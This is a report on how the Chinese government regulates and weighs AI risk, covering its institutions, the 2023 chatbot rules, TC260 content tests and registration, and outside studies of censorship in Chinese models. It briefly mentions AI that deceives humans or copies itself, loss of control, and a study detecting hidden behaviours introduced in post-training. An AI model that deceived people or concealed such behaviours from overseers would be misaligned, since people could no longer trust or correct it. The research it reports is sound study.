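# How the Chinese Government Sees the Risks of Advanced AI

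## Who sets Chinese AI policy and how official statements are weighed

The Chinese government began writing binding rules for AI in the early 2020s, mainly to keep control over what people see online. Officials have since also warned of cyberattacks, weapons, and AI systems that people can no longer stop. Foreign specialists disagree about how seriously Beijing takes these larger dangers. The evidence is hard to interpret because many bodies with very unequal authority issue statements on AI, and because Chinese uses one word for safety from accidents, security against attackers, and the political security of the Communist Party.

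### The institutions

China's cabinet, the State Council, runs the ministries, but the Communist Party outranks it. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the Politburo, a body of about two dozen leaders, head the Party. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mapped the other bodies involved in AI policy for American negotiators in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026). Sheehan warned that parts of the map are informed speculation because outsiders can barely see the rivalries between these bodies.

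On this account, the top leaders and the Party's commissions approve policy and set its direction but rarely work on detailed requirements. The State Council issues major development plans, such as the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the whole economy. Almost every regulation comes from the ministry level below it.

The most important body at that level for AI risk is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. It led the writing of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content and, in 2023, chatbots. For most of that time it worried about what it calls "content security", meaning that it didn't want AI to undermine its existing controls on online speech. Sheehan estimates that the CAC and the organisations under it turned only in the last two years or so to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks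 and the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Accounts differ on whom the CAC answers to. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Sheehan describes it as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi used to chair and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Sheehan is probably right about the formal position. The industry ministry (MIIT) issued its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan for AI in factories, jointly with several other agencies, including the commission's office, which the translators note is the same body as the CAC. Either way, the CAC is an inward-looking Party organ that deals with ideology and has little experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials.

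TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the CAC and turns general rules into technical requirements. It recently set up a working group on AI safety and security. Sheehan expects this group to become one of the main channels through which the state deals with the most advanced models.

The economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has less clearly defined power. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership was alarmed by the gap between China and the United States and apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this, and it isn't clear how well the coordination works, but since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations. It also runs the AI+ plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology has lost influence. It led AI planning in 2017 and later led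 work on ethics principles, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mostly advised the Party leadership on where the science is going and has had only an indirect role in regulation.

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad, and its arms control department coordinates the ministry's work on AI. Sheehan mentions the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, only for its part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, but its minister, Chen Yixin, can attract attention when he speaks about AI. In September 2026, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported his call for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

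Across China's AI policy system, Sheehan found that the officials with the most experience of dealing with Americans often have little real power, while those with power often lack both the experience and the desire to deal with them.

### Which texts count for most

zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index, lists 40 official documents from 2017 to October 2026. State Council opinions on AI and employment appear there next to a draft list of export restrictions and the third edition of a technical safety framework. A reader has to sort them.

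Official statements can be weighed by whether a regulator can punish someone for ignoring them and by how close their author is to Xi. A statement often ranks high on one measure and low on the other. No company is fined for disregarding a speech by Xi, but ministries will build plans around it. A CAC regulation binds every company in its scope, even though the Politburo may never have discussed its details. The order below is therefore rough, and the top two rows carry different kinds of authority.

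| Kind of text | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Speech by Xi or another top leader | Sets the direction for officials and for later documents |
| Binding regulation | Obliges companies, with penalties |
| National standard | Spells out how to comply; often voluntary on paper, less so in practice |
| Non-binding guidance | Shows what official experts think, and may turn into a standard |
| Essay in a Party journal such as *Qiushi* | Shows which arguments the Party is willing to print; the author's rank matters a great deal |
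| Commentary in a state newspaper | Ranges from near-official to merely tolerated |
| Report by a state think tank | Informs a ministry without committing it |
| Remark by a scientist | Commits the scientist |

A leader's words gain force when the Party turns them into a formal directive. Such a directive has "the collective authority of the entire central leadership", according to *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* (2023), and goes to local Party committees and governments. Speeches and editorials are looser channels. The Party also has fixed formulas, called *tifa*, that express a political judgement, and its media repeat them word for word. RAND, the American research institute, advises readers to check whether a phrase comes from the leadership and whether it appears in Party documents. The number of times a phrase occurs in one speech does not show how important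 it is.

Standards owe much of their force to the CAC. According to China Media Project, a company must file a model with the regulator and meet its standards before it can legally launch the model in China. Guidance is not enforced this way. The first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, kept to current harms and left out emerging frontier risks, according to the specialist newsletter *AI Safety in China #21*. Loss of human control appeared instead in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judged that control of politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules up to then. They also expected China to turn guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance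 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that guidance matters even before it becomes binding, because the CAC was in no hurry to issue more hard law after the chatbot rules and used the framework's yearly updates to keep its influence.

The magazine Novasia ranks the *People's Daily* as the most authoritative Chinese newspaper and the *Global Times*, a tabloid that publishes many professors and retired generals, as the least, and complains that Western outlets quote the tabloid first. The *People's Daily* reserves certain pen names for authoritative commentaries, and CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy texts, identifies "Xuan Yan" as one of them. Think-tank reports are easier to overrate, because their publishers often belong to a ministry. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* includes a white paper on generative AI from an academy under the industry ministry.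 The concerns it raises about online information and network security are evidence of what the ministry's experts were thinking, but not of what the ministry had decided.

Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote the "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" now in circulation, which calls for tighter governance of advanced AI systems. It has no legal effect, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains, and the rules that do bind companies are mostly administrative measures from the CAC and other agencies. The draft is decent evidence of what Chinese law professors want, but someone who sees only its title and the call for tighter governance could wrongly report that Beijing is about to regulate the most powerful models by statute.

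### *Anquan* and political security

Official Chinese statements on AI can be hard to interpret because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually suggests accidents and misbehaving systems, while security suggests attackers. Chinese officials can write a whole policy without specifying which they mean. *China's National Security in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, May 2025), a white paper published in Chinese and English, has a heading in which a single *anquan* covers networks, data and AI. The official English version translates it as "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security". Elsewhere, the white paper uses *anquan* both for preventing workplace accidents and for keeping the Party in power.

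This has led to a disagreement about what Chinese AI companies have promised. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as a sign of surprising agreement between Chinese and Western developers about safeguards against catastrophe. The China Media Project objected that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to a CAC-backed AI *anquan* standard, whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official values. The standard is good evidence of what *anquan* means by default in Chinese regulation, but weaker evidence of what it means in the pledge, because a company can censor its chatbot and also worry about losing control of a model. The only safe way to tell what a given text means by *anquan* is to check which risks it names.

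Political security has a much narrower definition. In the white paper, the government calls it the "lifeline" of national security and defines its core as the security of state power and of the political system, which for China means the Party's rule and the socialist system. Political security also covers ideology, including Marxism's guiding position and a "healthy and clean cyberspace".

All this comes from what officials call the "holistic approach to national security", which Xi introduced in April 2014. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm* (English translations of the name vary) describes it as a "maximalist conception of security" that blurs the lines between external and internal threats, and between economics, culture and diplomacy. The concept reflects party leaders' fear, which predates Xi, that Western powers hope to bring down communist governments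 from within. They took the Soviet collapse as proof of what happens to a party that ignores this threat. Blanchette's *Ideological Security as National Security* contrasts the breadth of Xi's concept with democracies, where it says politicians have had no concerted discussion of how far national security should extend. The 2025 white paper names twenty fields of security, including AI, which is not among the ten or so in the passage of Xi's 2014 speech that the Center for Strategic Translation quotes.

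The most useful sentence in the white paper for understanding AI policy may be an instruction to keep "nonpolitical risks from evolving into political threats". An official who follows it will treat job losses or a chatbot scandal as problems that could lead to a challenge to the Party, even if they start as economic or family matters.

These texts consistently pair security with development. In Xi's formula, as China Daily (2025) gives it, development is the foundation of security and security is the precondition for development. The white paper likens the pair to the wings of a bird. The official English of one line reads "stagnation leads to insecurity", but the Chinese is closer to "failing to develop is the greatest insecurity". On that view, slowing AI down is itself a security risk. The same pairing appears in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, where the first principle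 calls for equal emphasis on development and security and the next puts innovation first. Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that Beijing, despite its talk of balance, weighed the opportunities of development more heavily than the risks.

### The most advanced models, and how far behind China is

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The gravest fear about them is loss of control (失控, *shikong*), in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A one-party state has its own reason to dislike this prospect because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control.

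Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) explains that the developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, modify and run it, even if the training data stay secret. A regulator can order a company to switch off a chatbot, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. It also has little time to prepare. According to measurements by Epoch AI, an American research group, the best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

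American companies still build the strongest models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. He pointed to export controls, domestic chip systems that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

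Other figures make the race look much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October. *China Daily* is a state newspaper, but that doesn't necessarily make its figure wrong. Scores bunch together when all the leading models do well on a test, so a gap of a few per cent and a lag of half a year can both be real. An overall score can also hide weakness in a particular area. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

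The gap in computing power is very large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. It forecasts that the Chinese site will stay far behind until at least 2028. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the company's total output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

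Being behind American companies affects how Chinese companies think about the dangers of AI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) collects the views of a dozen specialists. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, thinks Chinese firms are more serious than most people believe about building AI that matches human experts across the board. But he says they see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to solve the hard problems of security and of making such systems do what people intend, and they expect to be able to borrow the solutions.

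## The 2023 rules for chatbots

Chinese companies were already behind when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The CAC published draft rules for their chatbots on 11 April 2023. In July, seven agencies led by the CAC issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The Measures are still China's main regulation for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Both versions are public, so readers can compare them clause by clause to see which demands the government dropped and which it kept.

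### What the Measures require

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) sets out what a chatbot may produce. In the English text in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, the first duty is to uphold the core socialist values. The article then forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, promotes separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Its other duties concern discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, people's health, reputation and privacy, and the transparency and accuracy of the service. The Measures do not address AI that escapes human control.

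Article 4 binds users as well as companies. Article 9 holds the company responsible as the producer of the content, even when a user deliberately prompts a forbidden answer. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that China treats information control as "a core design requirement" of AI, and that companies must in practice keep politically sensitive material out of their training data. The first claim is a fair reading of Article 4, but the second goes beyond the Measures, which require only that companies use lawful sources and improve data quality. The detailed rules on filtering came later, in technical standards.

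Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, using a procedure from the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The Measures don't define the quoted phrase, which comes from older internet rules. In effect, officials have to judge whether a service could sway what people think or bring them together to act, not how capable its model is.

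Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can give its staff a chatbot, and a laboratory can train the strongest model in the country and test it for months, without filing anything under Article 17. The exemption makes sense for a regulator concerned with what the public reads, but it would be a serious gap in a law against dangerous capabilities, since a model can do damage before its developer launches it.

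### What changed between the draft and the final text

DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), a translation of the draft from a Stanford project, prints the Chinese alongside the English. The main differences from the final version are these:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covers "research, development, and use" of generative AI products | Exempts those who offer no service to the mainland public |
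| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and within three months train the model not to repeat it | Stop it promptly, correct the model (no fixed deadline) and report to the authorities |
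| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Only services with public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation |
| Identity of users | Users must give their real names | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No fine of its own, but warnings, orders to correct and suspension |

The accuracy clause was the least realistic. Language models produce plausible text that is sometimes false, and no developer has yet prevented this, so every chatbot would have violated the draft from launch. The guarantee on training data was also unrealistic, because nobody can guarantee that text gathered from across the internet is true.

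Some of the other changes are smaller than they look. One can read the draft's Chinese sentence on scope as covering research only where it leads to a public service, in which case the final version mostly clarified the scope. The fine that was dropped was at most about $14,500, a small sum for a company like Alibaba. Companies still face penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes, and Wang notes that an amendment raised the penalties in that law from January 2026.

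The final version is stricter than the draft in one respect, because Article 14 now requires companies to report illegal content to the authorities as well as stop generating it. Companies must also keep records on users who break the law with a chatbot, and report those too. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, still thought that companies had less of a duty to police illegal content than under the draft, and welcomed the end of the three-month deadline.

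The government didn't soften the rules on political content. The final list of forbidden content is longer than the draft's, with new entries on endangering national security and interests, harming the nation's image and undermining social stability. Officials did remove the ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, though the entry on "social stability" forbids much of the same content.

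The final version also has longer passages on growth than the draft. Articles 5 and 6 encourage domestic chips and algorithms, shared computing power and the release of public data for training. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but it issued the final version with the NDRC and the ministries for science, education and industry, whose main work is not censorship.

*Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times report republished by Malaysia's The Star in early 2026, explains that early Chinese models learned from open-source models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia. Cutting companies off from such material would have set them back by months. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the reporters that influential technology companies have succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage. The report also says, imprecisely, that the draft required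 all training data to reflect core socialist values. The draft applied those values to output and required training data to comply with the Cybersecurity Law and similar laws. A strict official might have interpreted that requirement very broadly, so the companies had reason to worry.

All this suggests that the government gave way where companies couldn't comply or would have lost too much time, but held firm on politics. Scott Singer told the same reporters that the Party avoids rules that would stall growth because its legitimacy depends on growth. If he's right, the government gave up some control not only to help the economy grow but also to protect the Party.

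The rules still burden companies. When the Chinese developer Zhipu filed to go public in Hong Kong, it warned investors that it was subject to half a dozen or more AI regulations and couldn't be sure officials would always find it in compliance.

### How the rules became a test

Article 4 doesn't specify how officials will check whether a chatbot upholds core socialist values. The standards committee TC260 supplied a method on 29 February 2024 in technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to the 2024 translation by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a provider that files a service should assess it by this method and submit the assessment report.

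The document starts with the training data. Before collecting from a website or dataset, the provider must check a sample, and if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy information", it may not use any of that source. After collecting, the provider must check the data again with the same threshold. Providers may not train on material that the state blocks online. A provider that builds on another company's model must choose one that the regulator has already accepted.

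The general provisions of TC260-003, which sets out China's content tests, also briefly address much larger dangers. Providers should pay attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. So by early 2024, China's standard-setters knew about these risks and thought them worth mentioning.

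The passage isn't in the national standard that followed. TC260 turned its document into GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in the number marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction ties it to filing and registration. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the finished standard, shows a longer and more procedural text with 31 risks in five groups. For most of them the standard also sets a minimum amount of test material:

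| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | none | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | none | 20 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | none | 20 |

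The first group begins with incitement to subvert state power, but it also includes pornography, violence and false information. Political questions don't necessarily dominate the test, which requires at least 400 questions on core socialist values and 450 on discrimination. Politics is more prominent in the keyword list, which has twice as many entries per risk for core socialist values as for discrimination.

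The minimums don't show how widely testers interpret each risk. The China Media Project examined a set of sample questions whose publishers marketed it as a supplement to the standard. A body involved in drafting the standard had helped create the set. In it, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation can count as undermining national unity. Academic research and public art can fall under terrorism or extremism. A company that follows such a set will train its model to avoid many subjects besides calls for revolution.

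To prepare for the assessment, a provider first compiles at least 10,000 keywords and updates them every week. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, in every language and medium that the service offers, and updates them every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, which seems lenient for a government so anxious about political content. Part of the explanation is that the standard applies the 90% mark to "model-generated content", meaning the model's direct output before any other processing. The finished service also has filters that screen what users type, so the public should see fewer of the failures. The mark doesn't distinguish between risks, so in principle all 100 bad answers could be political, though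 it's hard to imagine officials approving such a model.

Two further sets of questions deal with refusals. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, spread over the risks in the first two groups, and the other has at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover topics including China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each topic.

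The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of those in the second. Testers may use as few as 300 questions from each set, in which case the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and may refuse no more than 15 from the second.

A company that blocked every question mentioning the Party, Xinjiang or Taiwan could easily pass the first half, but it would fail the second, because many of the ordinary questions there are about China's system, ethnic groups and history. The regulators evidently want chatbots to discuss these subjects within the official limits, which is harder to engineer than a list of banned words.

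The pass marks differ in standing because the 90% mark is in the main text of the standard, while the 95% and 5% figures come from an appendix of reference methods. The main text only instructs providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer everything else.

In practice, officials may have demanded much more than the standard requires. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the regulator made companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Even the lower figures are ten times the minimums in the 2025 standard, so either officials went well beyond the written rules or their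 demands have since come down. However, CSET's translators think it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the finished standard when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### From application to registration

For chatbots, filing (*bei'an*, 备案) works more like a licence, although the Chinese word suggests that a company merely notifies the state. The industry bureau of the southern city of Guangzhou (广州市工业和信息化局) sets out the steps in a guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

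A company with its own model starts at the provincial office of the CAC, which gives it a form and a list of points to assess. The company runs its own tests and puts together a file that includes the safety assessment report, the user agreement and privacy policy, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. It also sets up two kinds of test account for officials, one with the extra moderation layer and one without, so that they can see both what the public would see and what the model produces on its own.

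The provincial office reads the file and runs its own safety tests. If the model fails, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again. If it passes, the province sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology again. The company then receives a filing number if the CAC approves the application, or has to start over if it doesn't. In Beijing, the process took two months on average by February 2026, after the city introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in the country.

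Many companies have no model of their own and connect their app to someone else's. If that model already has a filing number, the app needs only registration (登记), a lighter procedure that local CAC offices handle and that requires no safety assessment report. An app that is already online must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

The CAC's latest count, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions as of 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, the number of filed services grew by two thirds and the number of registered apps or functions more than doubled. Foreign companies also file, and Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence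 to iPads and laptops, according to a headline of 9 November linked from 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

The burden of testing hasn't kept many companies out of the market. But the tests may shape what companies build, since any firm that wants Chinese users has to design its model around the same question sets.

### Labels and enforcement

The Measures also require providers to label generated images and video in line with rules on "deep synthesis" (the official term for AI-made media) that came into force in January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview for companies by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that those rules cover synthetic text, voices, music, images and virtual people, and focus on whether content is authentic. More detailed labelling rules, in effect since 1 September 2025, require both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata.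 Online platforms must check for the hidden label when users upload files.

Labels help the authorities fight both fraud and political rumours, so they are weaker evidence of political motives than the content tests. Officials seem to take the labels seriously. In February 2026 the internet regulators cracked down on false information that carried no AI label, according to the contents page of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

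Enforcement against chatbots began before the Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services in China without the necessary permits (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). Since then, the CAC has relied largely on campaigns. One in 2025 dealt with 3,500 mini-apps, which run inside larger apps such as WeChat. The China Media Project thought the campaign had achieved little, because software for making fake nude pictures was still easy to find on Telegram. Tencent, WeChat's owner, also appears to have removed videos that explained how to access ChatGPT from inside China.

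The campaign that began in April 2026 was larger. Its first targets included weak content filters, missing labels, the deliberate poisoning of training data, and services that had skipped filing or registration. By July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and taken down nine open-source datasets, according to 第一财经's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The notice names companies only to credit them with improvements. Huawei added a check for filing numbers and labels to its app store. The campaign also covered more than speech, as the developer MiniMax worked on blocking users who wanted help with viruses and phishing software.

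In the second phase, the regulators told the operators of the leading chatbots, including Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, to check their own services for content harmful to minors. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that officials had removed 5.61 million illegal items since the campaign started, although the notice on the first phase had already given a figure of more than 6 million. Such totals show that officials were active, but they are too unreliable to measure how well the rules work.

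The police have been more candid. During 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local forces inspect models and services that had already completed filing or registration. 每日经济新闻 carried the bureau's findings on 6 December in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau reminded companies that filing is an entry procedure and doesn't prove that a service is secure. It complained of security equipment that companies buy and never use, and of rules that exist only on paper. It also found that most operators still put their resources into making the model "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable controls over their outputs and data. This is unsurprising, since for three years a company's chance of launching a chatbot had depended heavily on what the chatbot said.

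## Tests of what Chinese chatbots will not say

Since 2023, researchers outside China have been testing the results of companies' efforts to make their models "say fewer wrong things". They put the same questions to Chinese and Western models and count refusals, errors and answers that repeat the official line. Many of the Chinese models treat Chinese politics differently from other subjects, though the size of the difference depends on the model, the language of the question and what the researchers count as censorship.

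### Refusals, errors and stock answers

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in 2026 by Pan and Xu, two scholars of Chinese politics, is the broadest comparison of refusals and errors. Pan and Xu put 145 questions to nine models, four Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American (three versions of OpenAI's GPT and two of Meta's Llama 2). The questions covered events censored on social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in both Chinese and English (only Chinese for Ernie Bot).

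When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The two groups differed less clearly in their error rates. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, did no worse than the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. That may be censorship, but models also generate false claims about people who are barely covered in their training data.

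Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The contrast between topics is more useful. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. That shouldn't happen if the Chinese models were simply weaker or built for customers with different tastes.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that on sensitive subjects it often skipped the reasoning and went straight to a refusal or a stock patriotic paragraph. They took topics from articles that Chinese censors had deleted, collected English questions about them, and removed any that American models flagged as harmful. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 questions that R1 censored. R1 answered 97% of these with a stock patriotic paragraph.

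R1 censored all 10,030 questions in that dataset because the researchers had discarded any it didn't censor, so the total isn't a censorship rate. For a fairer measure, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and the lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. When the researchers translated the original 10,030 questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

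In September 2025, CAISI, a testing centre within the US standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American ones. The test used 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

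NIST's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to doubt its neutrality. But NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which tested a model that Moonshot released in November 2025, included a finding that weakens the case for warning American users away. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, as many as the most censored DeepSeek model. In English it agreed with only 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few.

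### Three places where control can act

A model first learns language and facts from a large amount of text. Chinese-language text has been censored for decades, so it contains plenty of state media and few accounts of protests. This can affect a model's answers even if its developer does nothing to censor them. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers, a stage called post-training, and can teach it to refuse or to give the official line. Finally, the developer can add filters, which are separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes.

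Filters are the easiest of the three to isolate because they run on the company's servers, so they don't affect an open-weight model that someone downloads and runs on their own machine. R1 still censored its answers when people ran it this way, so at least some of its limits are in the model itself.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied the filters directly by intercepting the traffic between five Chinese chat services and a browser. In March 2025 the researchers asked 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. When they asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent the model's ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, and the site's filter then replaced it with a content warning.

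The services differed enormously in how many of the 80 questions their filters blocked at least once:

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Doubao could be more restricted than its low figure suggests. Its developer, ByteDance, may rely more on training the model to avoid sensitive topics, which this method doesn't count.

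The effect of censored data is harder to separate from that of post-training. Sceptics can argue that a model trained on censored Chinese text will avoid sensitive subjects without being taught to. Data certainly has some effect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 further on Chinese state-scripted news. After only 6,400 examples, the model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

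But several results are hard to explain by data alone. Pan and Xu found that asking in English removed only a little of the difference between Chinese and American models, when it should have removed most of it if Chinese text were the main cause. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models the same sensitive questions. The models usually gave false or evasive answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

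*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers adjusted a version of Qwen2.5 from before post-training until its internal activity on harmless prompts matched that of the finished model. The two models then also matched on other subjects, but not on sensitive Chinese politics. The same procedure on Llama 2 produced no such mismatch. This suggests that the behaviour came from post-training, though the researchers do not claim that Alibaba intended it.

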